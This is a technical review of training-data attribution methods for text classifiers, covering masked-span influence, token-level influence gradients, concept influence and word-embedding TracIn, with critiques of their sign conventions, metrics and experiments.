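TracIn++ ranks first in every column. It is also much faster than the Hessian methods, which took about 20 minutes per test text, or nearly three days for 200 texts.

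The strangest result is the 8.60% label agreement for TracIn+ on MAMS. MAMS has three labels, so if they were equally common, a random order would agree about a third of the time. TracIn+ must be systematically ranking examples with non-matching labels at the top. Zhang and colleagues attribute the low score to a weakness of label agreement as a measure, since TracIn+ does well on semantic agreement for the same dataset. But TracIn+ has the lowest value on both measures on Sentihood, so their explanation only works for MAMS. A sign problem would explain the low label agreement on both datasets.

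### Which end of the ranking is the top?

Suppose the training text and the test text are identical and we mask the same span in both. A span should support itself more than almost any other span does, so we would expect a large positive score. With $d = g(z) - g(z_{\setminus s})$, however, the printed formula gives

$$\text{IF}^{++} = -d^\top H^{-1} d.$$

When the Hessian is positive definite, this score is minus a squared norm, so it is negative for every nonzero $d$. For example, if $d = (2, 1)$ and $H$ is the identity matrix, the score is −5. TracIn++, as printed, is also negative for every nonzero $d$. Yet Zhang and colleagues introduce their scores by saying that a more important training span should get a higher score.

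The minus sign is needed because IF+ and IF++ both describe what happens as the weight moves in the direction that removes the training span. Removing a helpful span raises the test loss, so IF+ is positive, but it lowers the importance of the test span, so IF++ is negative. Reversing the sign of IF++ makes a positive value mean support in both cases.

The paper's appendix doesn't resolve the conflict. Its derivation of IF++ starts from the classifier's raw outputs instead of the loss and arrives at the same sign. Its derivation of TracIn++ wrongly writes the gradient descent step as $+\lambda\nabla L$, which would increase the loss. With the correct minus sign, TracIn++ is positive for identical spans, so the two printed formulas match only because of this error.

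The sign matters because the wrong sorting order would put the most opposed spans first, and Zhang and colleagues don't say whether they sorted scores in descending or ascending order. If they had used TracIn++ as printed and sorted in descending order, most of the top examples should have had a different label from the test text, but 78.03% had the same label. Ascending order would explain that figure, but it would probably also have given TracIn+ high label agreement, because masking the words that justify a label tends to produce negative scores for examples with the test text's label.

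The numbers fit best if the researchers sorted from largest to smallest and their code gave IF++ and TracIn++ the opposite of the printed sign. This is an inference, which could be checked against the code in IBM's *TracInF* repository, a read-only archive since July 2024.

The baseline may have a similar problem. Zhang and colleagues print plain IF with Koh and Liang's sign, which gives the most harmful examples the largest scores. If they sorted those scores from the largest down too, IF's 21.63% on MAMS was measured on the most harmful examples instead of the most helpful, and the gap between IF and IF++ is little evidence of the value of spans. However, the 53.00% on Sentihood doesn't clearly support this reading.

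### What the tests measure

Semantic agreement has a more basic problem, because it relies on the same masking operation as the scores it evaluates. To represent a span, Zhang and colleagues subtract the model's final representation of the masked text, $f_{\setminus s}$, from that of the full text, $f$. They do the same for the test span and compute the cosine between the two differences.

We can see the overlap in a linear output layer, where the gradient is the prediction error $p - y$ multiplied by the representation $f$. If masking left the errors unchanged, the product of the two gradient differences, with the sign that makes support positive, would be

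$$\big[(p_{\text{test}} - y_{\text{test}})\cdot(p - y)\big]\,\big[(f_{\text{test}} - f_{\text{test}\setminus t})\cdot(f - f_{\setminus s})\big].$$

The second bracket is the numerator of the semantic-agreement cosine. The overlap is only partial, because in practice masking changes the errors and the gradients also cover two transformer layers. Still, a method that multiplies masking differences has a built-in advantage on a metric that compares them. Zhang and colleagues argue that the metric matches human judgement but report no study with human raters.

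This kind of bias has affected other work on explanations. *Double Trouble* (Pham, Bui and colleagues, 2021) compared two ways of scoring the words of a test text, deleting each word or replacing it with words that BERT suggests. Deletion ranked first and BERT replacement last when the evaluation deleted words, but BERT replacement ranked first when the evaluation used BERT to replace them.

The retraining test doesn't have this problem. Zhang and colleagues added up each training example's scores over all test texts, removed the 20% or 50% of examples with the highest totals, and retrained the model. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy the model lost. If a method finds useful examples, accuracy should drop a lot when they are removed.

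| Method | MAMS, top 20% | MAMS, top 50% | Sentihood, top 20% | Sentihood, top 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IF | 9.80 | 28.55 | 10.56 | 16.21 |
| IF+ | 5.64 | 1.47 | 16.21 | 18.53 |
| IF++ | 3.55 | 18.14 | 6.91 | 11.05 |
| TracInF | 9.80 | 22.30 | 9.23 | 27.83 |
| TracIn+ | 11.89 | 5.64 | 6.91 | 9.23 |
| TracIn++ | 16.05 | 18.14 | 9.23 | 4.58 |

No method is consistently best. For IF+ on MAMS, removing half the training data hurt performance less than removing a fifth, and the same happened for TracIn++ on Sentihood. Zhang and colleagues call these results inconclusive and suspect that retraining is too random to be a reliable metric. The table also has no row for removing random examples, so we can't tell which of these drops are larger than random removal would cause.

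Zhang and colleagues removed whole examples, so even a clean result would not have tested IF+ and TracIn+, which predict the effect of masking one span and keeping the rest of the example. A direct test would mask the top-scoring spans, retrain, and compare the result with masking random spans of the same length. *TAME* (2026) describes a test of this kind for language models, where each token has its own loss term. Training without the loss on the top-scored 40% of tokens cut one model's rate of misaligned answers from 8.6% to 0.4%, while dropping the loss on a random 40% left it at 8.0%.

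Editing training examples may have clearer effects than deleting them. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, used influence functions to select 2.5% of a language model's fine-tuning examples. Deleting these examples or doubling their weight had weak and inconsistent effects on how often the model declined to answer unanswerable questions. Rewriting the responses in the same examples had strong effects, larger than those of rewriting responses in random examples. Luo and colleagues note that their influence score doesn't predict the effect of rewriting, because a new response has a new gradient. The replacement formula does include the new gradient. But their result may not carry over to masking, because they replaced entire responses with text that taught a particular behaviour, while a mask only removes information.

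### Agreement with the final model

Zhang and colleagues also tested how closely each ranking follows the final model. They compared each ranking with TracIn++ computed at the final weights alone, and ran each comparison five times. The control was TracIn++ with the checkpoints from the last three epochs in place of the three variants.

| Method | Mean Spearman correlation (× 100) | Variance |
|---|---|---|
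| Control | 55.11 | 4.84 |
| TracIn++ | 60.14 | 3.57 |
| IF++ | 59.37 | 20.50 |

The means for TracIn++ and IF++ are almost the same, but IF++ has a much larger standard deviation, about 4.5 points compared with 1.9 for TracIn++. Zhang and colleagues conclude that TracIn++ is more stable and connect this with earlier evidence that influence functions are fragile in deep networks. However, they mention five runs in the table caption but discuss stability across test texts, so it isn't clear what the standard deviation measures. If it measures variation between runs, some of that variation may come from the training examples they sample at random to compute the Hessian, and averaging over more samples would reduce it.

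The reference favours TracIn++ because both are versions of the same method. A ranking based on an accurate inverse Hessian might have favoured IF++, and Zhang and colleagues mention using one as future work. They also acknowledge that agreeing with the reference doesn't make an explanation correct.

Given this advantage, 60 is a low correlation. If the three variants stay very close to the final weights, as the case for them assumed, their gradients and rankings should be nearly the same as those at the final weights. Perhaps a single training step changes the gradients more than expected, or perhaps Zhang and colleagues computed the gradients with dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, still on. They don't discuss the gap. Whatever the cause, the order of the training examples depends heavily on a detail of the method that should have little effect.

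### Masked text as unnatural input

Fine-tuning a classifier on ordinary reviews does not train it to label reviews that contain mask tokens. *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (Hase, Xie and Bansal, 2021) illustrates the problem with an extreme case, in which BERT is trained to classify single words as positive or negative. Masking any of these words leaves only a mask token. The model was never trained to label that input, so its output depends on the pretrained weights and the random seed. This also affects masked-span influence, which subtracts the gradient of the masked copy. Every positive word in this example would have the same masked copy and label, so the same arbitrary gradient would be subtracted for each.

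In a narrow sense, the replacement formula is correct, since it describes what happens when weight moves to a text with a mask in it. Hase and colleagues similarly point out that, for one particular trained model, the edit is undoubtedly what changed the output. But someone who reads that "unfulfilling" was influential is probably thinking of a comparison with an ordinary review that lacks the word, which wouldn't include an arbitrary reaction to mask tokens.

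How much this matters seems to depend on how much text we hide and how we hide it. Hase and colleagues removed 20%, 50% or 80% of the tokens from test texts in five ways and measured the drop in accuracy for BERT and RoBERTa. The two best methods were replacing the tokens with the mask token and blocking the model's attention to them. Setting embeddings to zero was up to 10.45 points worse than using the mask token. By this measure, the mask token was a good choice for Zhang and colleagues. It may also help that they left the lower layers of RoBERTa as pretrained, since the pretraining task was to fill in masked tokens.

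Pham and colleagues found no evidence that replacing a single word with a more natural substitute, suggested by BERT, works better than deleting it. One reason is that BERT often restores the original word. In "a good stepping stone", it gives "stepping" a probability of 0.98, so the text barely changes and the word gets a score near zero however much the classifier relies on it. Natural replacements did help LIME, a method that hides about half of the tokens at a time, in tests that retrained the classifier. Zhang and colleagues' spans can be whole clauses, so they fall somewhere between a single word and half of the text.

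*Necessity and Sufficiency for Explaining Text Classifiers* (2022), a study of hate-speech classifiers, found that using mask tokens instead of generated replacements changed the scores but not the overall trends. This supports using mask tokens for averages over many texts, but gives less support for using them to rank individual spans. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) treats the mask token as a clean baseline with no distribution problem, which is hard to reconcile with Hase and colleagues' argument. However, all of these experiments mask text at inference, and none measures how masking affects a training gradient.

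Hase and colleagues make masked text familiar to the model by also training it on a copy of each text with most of the tokens removed and the label unchanged. This lowered accuracy by 0.7 points on average over six datasets, but made models up to 22.9 points more accurate on texts with missing tokens. The remedy has a drawback for training data attribution, because the masked copies become part of the training data. The scores would then describe a different model, and masking a word in the original text would not remove it from any copy that kept it.

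## Highlighting tokens with the gradient of the influence score

Masking takes one extra gradient for every span. It takes less computation to leave the training text unchanged and calculate how its influence score would respond to a small change in each token's embedding, because one calculation covers every token. Koh and Liang derived the formula for this alongside their replacement formula. They used it to construct attacks, in which barely visible changes to training images flip a model's predictions on test images, but also noted that it can help identify the features of a training example that matter most for a test prediction.

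### From a mask to a nudge

Let $e_t$ be the embedding of token $t$ in the training text $z$, and shift it by a small vector $\delta$. The replacement formula depends on how the loss gradient of the text changes. For a small shift, that change is approximately $[\nabla_{e_t}\nabla_\theta L(z,\hat\theta)]\,\delta$, where the bracket is a matrix of second derivatives, taken once with respect to the weights and once with respect to the embedding. The influence score therefore changes by about $s_t\cdot\delta$, where

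$$s_t = \nabla_{e_t}\,\mathcal{I}(z,z_{\text{test}}) = \frac{1}{n}\big[\nabla_{e_t}\nabla_\theta L(z,\hat\theta)\big]^\top H^{-1}\,\nabla L(z_{\text{test}},\hat\theta).$$

Koh and Liang differentiate the test loss itself, so their version has the opposite sign. Here, moving the embedding in the direction of $s_t$ makes the training text more helpful to the test text.

As with whole-example scores, the same product of the inverse Hessian and the test gradient can be used for every training text. For each training text, software takes the dot product of this vector with the training gradient and differentiates the result with respect to all the embeddings at once.

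The gradient $s_t$ for each token is a vector, with 768 entries in BERT-Base, and must be reduced to a single number for a heatmap. The dot product $s_t\cdot(e_t - e_{\text{mask}})$ is a first-order estimate of the token's masked-span influence, and $s_t\cdot e_t$ estimates the effect of setting the embedding to zero. The length of $s_t$ measures sensitivity but discards the sign. A plain average of the entries is harder to interpret because opposite signs cancel. A gradient of $(3,-3)$ averages to zero even though the score is sensitive to the token.

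First-order estimates can also get the sign wrong, because replacing a word is not a small change. Take a classifier with one weight, equal to 1, which represents each text by a single number $f$ and gives it a probability $p = 1/(1+e^{-f})$ of being positive. For a positive training review and a positive test review with $f_{\text{test}} > 0$, the influence score is proportional to $(1-p)f$, where $p$ and $f$ are the training review's values. Suppose $f$ is 3 with the word "best" in the training review and 0 with the word masked. Masking the word lowers the score from 0.142 to 0, so the masked-span influence is positive. But the derivative at $f=3$ is −0.088, which gives a first-order estimate of −0.264. The derivative is negative because the classifier already fits the review well, so increasing $f$ further would shrink the remaining error, and with it the effect of training on the review.

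Integrated gradients, a standard method for scoring input words, fixes this particular problem. Instead of using the derivative at one point, it averages the derivatives along a straight path from a baseline, such as a text of all-zero embeddings, to the real text. The score of token $t$ is

$$(e_t - e_t^0)\cdot\int_0^1 \nabla_{e_t}\mathcal{I}\big(e^0+\alpha(e-e^0)\big)\,d\alpha,$$

where $e$ and $e^0$ are the embeddings of the whole text and of the baseline. In the example with "best", a path from 0 to 3 gives exactly 0.142. The token scores also add up to the difference between the influence of the real text and that of the baseline. In exchange, the method needs several gradients per text, and most points on the path are not the embeddings of any words, so the concern about unnatural inputs returns.

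### Two things called training-feature attribution

The name comes from Pezeshkpour, Jain and colleagues (2022), in *Combining Feature and Instance Attribution to Detect Artifacts*. They wanted to find artifacts, patterns that predict the label in a particular dataset but not in the task. In their example, a classifier has learned to associate exclamation marks with toxicity. For the harmless test message "yo! that's sick", the method would retrieve the training message "shut up!" and highlight its exclamation mark.

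The procedure starts with a set of test texts on which the model may be relying on an artifact. For each one, it ranks the training texts by influence or similarity and then scores the tokens in the highest- and lowest-ranked texts. Pezeshkpour and colleagues present the results in three ways:

- A heatmap over each retrieved text, for patterns that a person has to recognise.
- A list of the tokens that most often come top in the retrieved texts.
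- A logistic regression on word counts, trained to tell the most influential texts from the least influential. The words with the largest weights go on the list.

The token scores can come from differentiating the influence score, as in the formula for $s_t$, or from differentiating the model's output on the training text. The second method is ordinary saliency applied to a retrieved text, and only the first gives token influence in the strict sense. Ordinary saliency doesn't depend on the test text, so a training review that praises the service and criticises the food would get the same heatmap whether the test review was about service or food.

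Bacha and George (2025), in *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, take the cosine similarity between the training and test gradients and differentiate it with respect to the pixels of the training image. For a training photograph of a person and a dog, the resulting heatmap highlights the person when the test image shows a person and the dog when it shows a dog.

Pezeshkpour and colleagues describe both calculations, and a label such as "RIF+G" in their results could refer to either. G stands for gradient, and RIF for relative influence function, which divides the influence score by the length of the weight change that the training text causes, so that a few badly fitted texts don't top every ranking. Because their influence scores cover only BERT's last layer, the size of the training text's prediction error cancels out of RIF when there are two labels. Even the strict version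 of RIF+G would therefore measure only how a token changes the text's final representation, and would miss any effect the token has through the size of the prediction error.

The logistic regression finds words that are more common in influential texts. It doesn't measure token influence either, because such a word could merely occur alongside the words that make those texts influential.

### Film ratings and word overlap

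Some IMDB reviews contain a rating such as "8/10", which reveals the sentiment. Pezeshkpour and colleagues trained BERT on 5,000 reviews and tested it on 100 that contained a rating. Removing the rating flipped 9% of the predictions. Changing it to 1 in positive reviews and 10 in negative ones flipped 38%, so the model uses ratings. They then counted how often a number from 1 to 10 appeared among the top five tokens.

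To study word overlap, they trained a model on 10,000 MNLI pairs and looked at HANS pairs that it wrongly labelled as entailments. They counted a hit when the top token in the retrieved training pair occurred in both of that pair's sentences. Saliency on the test pair can't reveal this pattern, since every word of a HANS hypothesis is also in the premise.

In the table, EUC is similarity search by Euclidean distance, IG is integrated gradients and LR is the logistic regression.

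| Method | IMDB, rating in top five | HANS, top token in both sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 1.7% | 16.7% |
| G on the test text | 64.0% | – |
| IG on the test text | 78.0% | – |
| RIF alone | 0.0% | 32.0% |
| RIF+G | 98.0% | 37.9% |
| EUC+G | 84.0% | 71.6% |
| RIF+IG | 78.0% | 39.5% |
| EUC+IG | 53.0% | 80.9% |
| RIF+LR | 48.0% | – |
| EUC+LR | 99.0% | – |

Pezeshkpour and colleagues conclude that training-feature attribution generally finds ratings more often than saliency on the test text does. With plain gradients, its hit rate is higher by 20 or 34 percentage points. But with integrated gradients, the hit rate stays at 78% with RIF and falls to 53% with similarity search.

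The comparison also favours the combined methods. Saliency on the test text has to find the rating in a single review. The combined methods take the top token from each review in the top and bottom 10% of the ranking (1,000 of the 5,000 training reviews) and list the five most frequent. If the model relies on ratings everywhere, the top tokens of 1,000 random reviews might give the same list, but the table doesn't include this baseline. The lists for different test reviews may also be nearly identical, in which case the 98% mostly counts the same success repeatedly.

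Pointwise mutual information, a much simpler method, seems to have found the artifact too. It measures how strongly each word is associated with a label in the training data, without using a model. The paper gives it 20%, which is the share of ratings in a single list of five tokens for the whole dataset, so one of the five was a rating. Under the rule for the other methods, that would count as a hit for every review. Pezeshkpour and colleagues warn that the figures aren't directly comparable, because their own methods benefit from test texts that contain the artifact.

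On HANS, highlighting adds only 6 to 8 points to the 32.0% for RIF alone. Similarity search with highlighting does much better, at 71.6% and 80.9%, but the table has no row for similarity search without highlighting. In their 2021 comparison, the top pairs from similarity search had much more word overlap than those from influence functions. Some of the 71.6% and 80.9% may therefore come from retrieving pairs with more shared words, regardless of which token the gradient picks.

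### What masking the test text can confirm

Pezeshkpour and colleagues trained a classifier on 5,000 tweets labelled as hate speech, offensive or non-toxic. After they excluded words from a hate-speech lexicon, the top tokens in the training tweets retrieved for misclassified test tweets were "@", "white", "trash", "!", "you" and "is". Saliency on the test tweets gave a different list, which included "the", the colon and the full stop. Because nobody had reported these patterns before, they checked them by masking each token in the test tweets and counting how many predictions flipped.

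| Masked token | Predictions flipped |
|---|---|
| white | 33.3% |
| you | 13.6% |
| the | 12.7% |
| is | 12.5% |
| . | 12.1% |
| : | 11.1% |
| @ | 10.5% |
| ! | 7.6% |
| & | 7.1% |
| trash | 5.0% |
| Random token | 1.8% |

Every token on either list beats the random baseline. The paper doesn't report how many tweets contained each token, so the 33.3% for "white" could be based on very few tweets. The check also doesn't show that the training-side method is better, since "the" and the colon, which ordinary saliency found, flipped more predictions than "!" and "trash".

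More importantly, masking a token in a test tweet can show that the model uses it, but not which training tweets caused it to. "White" could occur in hundreds of training tweets, and the retrieved ones might have contributed no more than the rest. Testing this would require masking "white" in the retrieved tweets, retraining the model, and comparing the effect with that of masking it in other training tweets.

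The same gap affects their result on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about Wikipedia passages. For a question of the form "Is X the same as Y?", the most influential training question often had the same form. For each test question, they trained the logistic regression to separate the ten most influential examples from the ten least influential, and "same" was among the ten highest-weighted words for half of the test questions that contained it. Twenty texts are very few for a regression with a weight for every word. They got clearer evidence by changing the test questions to "Is X different from Y?", which should reverse every answer but flipped only 23% of the predictions. The classifier's predictions apparently depend too little on what is being asked, though we can't tell from this which training questions are responsible.

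Bacha and George come closer to the right test, though only with images. They trained a small network on 90% of the CIFAR-10 training set and set the rest aside. For each of 50 test images, they took the 20 most helpful of the unused images, kept only the highest-scored pixels and replaced the others with the dataset average. They then trained the network for one step on these altered images and measured the change in test loss. Keeping the top 10% of pixels lowered the loss by 0.156, compared with 0.083 for a random 10%. Keeping the top 20% lowered it by 0.078, while keeping a random 20% raised it by 0.083.

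This is direct evidence that the heatmaps locate pixels that matter for training, at least over a single step. But the 1,000 image pairs share only 50 test images, so the reported confidence intervals are probably too narrow. Oddly, the top 30% of pixels lowered the loss by only 0.042, far less than the top 10% did. Perhaps the partly blanked images are unnatural enough to have effects of their own. The same test would be easy to run on text by keeping the top tokens of a review, masking the rest and taking one training step.

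They also show that a heatmap of a training image can highlight a feature that the test image lacks. They put a red square in the corner of every training image of a sheep, but not in the test images. The model then often mistook sheep without the square for cows. A standard saliency map of one such test image highlighted the sheep, while the heatmap of the most influential training image highlighted the square. The IMDB experiment couldn't show this advantage because every test review contained a rating.

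### Do the highlights help people?

Pezeshkpour and colleagues also asked nine graduate students to find artifacts that the researchers had added to IMDB reviews. These were neutral adjectives, first names or gendered pronouns that indicated the label in the training data but not in the test data. Each student did three tasks, each with a different method and type of artifact. In each task, they saw ten misclassified reviews with explanations and could try their own inputs on the model.

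| Explanation | Artifacts identified | Model queries | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Influential examples (RIF) | 3.7% | 6.4 | 8.0 |
| Saliency on the test text (IG) | 31.6% | 22.1 | 8.2 |
| Influential examples with highlights (RIF+G) | 47.0% | 28.6 | 10.1 |

Whole examples were nearly useless, and the students who were shown them mostly gave up early. RIF+G's lead over integrated gradients is less certain because each figure comes from only nine sessions, some artifacts may have been easier to find than others, and the students who used RIF+G also queried the model more and spent longer on the task. The study tests only whether the highlighted training words helped people guess what the researchers had planted, not whether those words caused the errors.

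### Concepts as units

A reader may care less about a particular word than about a concept such as bad service, which reviewers can express in many ways. Sun, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *CLIF*, use concept bottleneck models, which first turn a text into one number per named concept, such as food, service or noise, and then compute the label from those numbers alone. Their influence score for concept $j$ in a text $z$ is

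$$\frac{\partial\hat t}{\partial v_j}\;\nabla L(z)^\top Q^{-1}\,\nabla L(z),$$

where $v_j$ is the value of the concept, $\hat t$ is the model's output and $Q$ is the Hessian.

Only one text appears in the formula, so this isn't the derivative of a training text's influence on a test text. The part with the Hessian is the text's influence on itself and is the same for every concept. The ranking of concepts within a text therefore depends only on $\partial\hat t/\partial v_j$. The last step of the paper's model is linear, so this derivative is a fixed weight. Any two reviews with the same predicted label would get the same ranking of concepts, even if one was about the food and the other about the noise.

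The experiments don't test the concept scores either. On CEBaB, a dataset of restaurant reviews, Sun and colleagues mislabeled 100 of the 1,755 training examples, chosen at random. BERT's accuracy fell from 71.28% to 68.78%, and returned to 71.29% when they set the weights of those examples to zero. They credit influence functions with finding the harmful examples, but they had chosen the examples themselves and could ignore them without computing influence scores. For concepts, they report that altering the most harmful one changed its score from −5.67 to −3.21, which compares the score only with its own earlier value.

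*CEBaB* (2022) offers a better check, at least of how the model's output depends on a concept. Its dataset pairs reviews with versions in which one concept has changed, so the difference between the model's outputs on the two versions can serve as the correct answer. Sun and colleagues report no such comparison.

Removal is well defined in concept bottleneck models. These models learn each concept from labels, so a concept label can have its own term in the loss, unlike a word in an ordinary classifier. *Editable Concept Bottleneck Models* uses influence functions to estimate, without retraining, the effect of removing individual concept labels, whole concepts or whole examples.

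Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, apply concepts to the other side of the calculation. They work with language models and represent a concept, such as an "evil" persona, as a direction $v$ in the model's internal activations. They then replace the test loss with $f_v$, the strength of the activation in that direction on a test prompt. With the sign chosen so that a positive score means that training on $z$ strengthens the concept, the score is

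$$-\nabla_\theta f_v(x_{\text{test}})^\top H^{-1}\,\nabla_\theta L(z).$$

Kowal and colleagues write it without the minus sign. The concept defines the question, but they still score whole training examples.

Their evaluation includes retraining, which the work on classifiers lacks. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on four datasets in which half of the examples contained bad medical advice, insecure code or similar faults. Removing the highest-scoring examples and retraining made the model's answers less "evil", as judged by another language model, and worked better than choosing examples with ordinary influence functions. A shortcut that compares only each example's activations with the concept direction took 57 seconds for 1,000 examples, while the full score took 1,170 seconds. The shortcut sometimes failed when the training data were far from the behaviour of interest, as with faulty solutions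 to maths problems.

Kowal and colleagues use a sparse autoencoder to describe what the influential examples have in common. It breaks activations down into many features, few of which are active at once. They score each feature by adding up the influence of all the examples in which it is active. For the "evil" persona, the top features concerned slavery, conspiracy theories and crime, while those from ordinary influence functions concerned topics such as tax relief and cooking. They report that their top feature scored nearly 2,000 times as high as the top one from influence functions, but the ratio means little because one score measures a change in activation and the other a change in loss. When they removed the examples behind their top features and retrained, the "evil" score fell further than when they removed the examples behind the top features from influence functions. Because they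 removed whole examples, the retraining can't separate the effect of a feature from the effect of the words around it.

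## Splitting the score over shared word embeddings

The embedding table of a text classifier has a separate row of weights for each word, and a gradient step on a training text changes only the rows for words in that text. *First is Better Than Last for Training Data Influence* (Yeh, Taly and colleagues, 2022) uses this to score words without masking or second derivatives. It computes TracIn on the embedding table alone and calls the result TracIn-WE. This score is exactly the sum of one term for each word that the training text and the test text share.

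### The trouble with shared weights

Yeh and colleagues found that scores from the last layer alone, the usual shortcut, give nearly the same list of influential training texts for very different test texts. In Toxicity, a set of online comments labelled toxic or non-toxic, one training comment was among the 20 most helpful or the 20 most harmful for 39 of 40 test comments. The loss term in the last-layer score, which is largest for badly fitted texts, seems to outweigh the similarity term. On average, the top 100 comments by last-layer TracIn included 49 of the top 100 by the loss term alone, but only 22 of the top 100 by similarity.

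In their preprint, Yeh and colleagues argued that the last layer keeps too little information about the words. Later they gave more emphasis to what they call the cancellation effect. Every training text uses the last layer's weights, and the texts push these weights in opposite directions. Suppose four texts have gradients of 5, −4, 5 and −5 on one such weight. The gradients sum to 1, so with a step size of 1 the weight changes by only 1. But if a test text has a gradient of 3 on this weight, the four texts get scores of 15, −12, 15 and −15. A weight that training hardly changed can therefore largely determine how the training texts are ranked.

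The cancellation ratio of a set of weights $W$ measures this:

$$C(W) = \frac{\sum_z \lVert\nabla_W L(z)\rVert}{\lVert\Delta W\rVert},$$

where $\Delta W$ is the change in the weights during training. In the example the ratio is 19/1 = 19. A weight that only one text uses has a ratio of 1.

Yeh and colleagues found that layers with a lower ratio did better in deletion tests, and that the embeddings had a low ratio. In *First is Not Really Better Than Last*, Vitel and Chhabra (2025) measured the ratio in larger models and also found it lowest in the embeddings.

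| Weights | RoBERTa-Large | Llama-3.2 1B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word embeddings | 2.2 | 2.9 | 3.5 |
| First quarter of the attention layers | 9.4 | 8.4 | 17.7 |
| Last quarter of the attention layers | 8.5 | 4.0 | 15.7 |
| Classification head | 8.5 | 3.1 | 20.5 |

Embeddings have low ratios partly because few texts contain any given rare word. The embeddings of frequent words can still have very high ratios, which the figure for the whole layer doesn't show. The Llama results also fit the theory poorly, because the classification head has almost as low a ratio as the embeddings, yet scores from the head were among the worst at finding bad training data.

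Vitel and Chhabra prove that weights with high cancellation can be useful. For example, a mislabelled text might have a gradient of 5 on some weight and a correctly labelled text a gradient of −5. These gradients cancel completely, but a test gradient of 3 gives the texts scores of 15 and −15, which separate them well. The theorem shows only that such cases exist. Their experiments are stronger evidence against the theory that low cancellation makes a layer better. If it did, a layer's cancellation ratio should have a clearly negative correlation with the accuracy of models retrained on data filtered with that layer's scores, but the Spearman correlations ranged from −0.4 to 0.3.

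The cancellation effect may come partly from leaving out the Hessian, whose inverse would shrink the contribution of weights that many texts affect. But in the deletion tests below, last-layer influence functions, which include the Hessian, did no better than last-layer TracIn.

### One term per shared word

Let $\theta_w$ be the embedding of word $w$. TracIn on the embedding table is a sum over the whole vocabulary of products of training and test gradients. If $w$ doesn't occur in a text, the classifier never looks up $\theta_w$, and the gradient of that text's loss with respect to $\theta_w$ is zero. Every term vanishes except those for words in both texts:

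$$\text{TracIn-WE}(z,z_{\text{test}}) = \sum_i \eta_i \sum_{w\,\in\, z\,\cap\, z_{\text{test}}} \frac{\partial L(z,\theta_i)}{\partial\theta_w}\cdot\frac{\partial L(z_{\text{test}},\theta_i)}{\partial\theta_w}.$$

If a word occurs several times in a text, its gradient is the sum of the gradients at each occurrence. Yeh and colleagues put a minus sign in front of the formula, but the scores in their examples follow the sign convention used here.

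The zeros also reduce the computation the method needs. BERT-Base has about 23 million embedding weights, but a text with 20 different words has non-zero gradients for only 15,360 of them. On a small convolutional network, scoring one pair of texts took 0.0004 seconds, or 20 seconds for 50,000 training texts. An influence function on a layer with 6,400 weights took 0.1 seconds per pair, or well over an hour for all 50,000. For long texts, Yeh and colleagues also propose a faster version that keeps only the ten positions with the largest gradients in each text.

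They illustrate the split with a training comment labelled non-toxic, which accuses someone of being "too lazy to fix tags yourself" and finishes with "end it. kill it now." There are two test comments, both toxic. The first tells someone "you are too lazy to remember anything", and the second mentions "the lazy days of summer" before urging the reader to end their life.

| Shared token | First test comment | Second test comment |
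|---|---|---|
| lazy | −7.62 | −0.25 |
| end | −0.30 | −3.12 |
| you | −0.29 | 0.25 |
| to | −0.15 | 0.54 |
| too | −0.27 | – |
| Start token | −0.28 | −0.17 |
| End token | −0.07 | −0.23 |
| Total given in the paper | −9.24 | −3.45 |

The training comment is harmful to both predictions, but mainly through "lazy" in the first case and "end" in the second.

The terms should add up to the total, but the listed ones sum to −8.98 for the first pair and −2.98 for the second. In the second pair, the missing part could come from the comma and the apostrophe, which appear in both comments but not in the paper's list. The first pair has no other shared tokens in the text as printed, so its gap of 0.26 is unexplained.

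The terms sum only to the influence that passes through the embedding table, and training on the comment also changes every other layer. To first order, each term is the fall in test loss that would result if training on the comment updated only that word's embedding. The term for "lazy" doesn't measure the effect of deleting "lazy" from the comment, because the classifier reads the words together, so deleting one would also change the gradients for "end", "you" and all the others.

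### Where context comes in

The gradient at each shared word passes back through all the layers above it, so the score depends on the rest of the text as well as on which words are shared. Yeh and colleagues demonstrate this with the word "not" in a few invented inference pairs, using the pretrained model DeBERTa. In the first pair, "I think he is very annoying" entails "I do not like him". They computed the product of the gradient for "not" in this pair with the gradient for "not" in each of three others.

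| Use of "not" in the other pair | Label | Gradient product |
|---|---|---|
| "I do not like to read" | Entailment | 0.34 |
| "I do not hate burying myself in books" | Contradiction | −0.12 |
| "She not only started playing the piano…" | Entailment | −0.05 |

The word "not" was about equally important to the prediction in all four pairs, so the differences come from its use in each sentence. The product is largest where "not" negates a similar statement under the same label, negative where the label differs, and close to zero where "not only" negates nothing. These are only four invented examples, but a plain word count would have treated all three comparisons alike.

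Context can also affect the score through tokens that every text contains. BERT and similar models add start and end tokens to each input, and the gradients of these tokens depend on the whole text. Yeh and colleagues report a product of 1.15 for the start and end tokens in a pair of examples about disliking something. When they replaced the second example with one about learning the piano, the product was −0.05. They describe the first two examples as having no words in common, but both contain "is", which the 1.15 doesn't include.

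These tokens make the total score more sensitive to meaning but make its split across words less informative. In two of the eight influential MNLI examples the paper prints for this method, the end token scores highest, so a reader learns that something about the text as a whole mattered but not which words.

### Deleting the top examples

To test the scores, Yeh and colleagues removed the $k$ most helpful training texts for a test text, retrained the model ten times, and averaged the change in its output for the correct label. They did the same with the $k$ most harmful texts. They tried ten values of $k$, from 10 to 100, on Toxicity (50,000 training texts and 40 test texts) and AG News (50,000 training texts and 100 test texts). The Toxicity experiments alone took 48,000 training runs of 10 to 20 minutes each.

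The table gives the average change over the ten values of $k$, which the paper calls the area under the deletion curve. Removing helpful texts should give a negative number and removing harmful ones a positive number. The TF-IDF method keeps the loss term of last-layer TracIn but measures similarity by shared words, with more weight on rare ones.

| Method | Toxicity, helpful removed | Toxicity, harmful removed | AG News, helpful removed | AG News, harmful removed |
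|---|---|---|---|---|
| Influence function, last layer | −0.008 | 0.014 | −0.018 | 0.033 |
| TracIn, last layer | −0.013 | 0.023 | −0.021 | 0.028 |
| TF-IDF with loss term | −0.067 | 0.063 | −0.090 | 0.072 |
| Word-embedding influence | −0.100 | 0.149 | −0.166 | 0.130 |
| Word-embedding influence, top ten positions | −0.099 | 0.151 | −0.174 | 0.131 |

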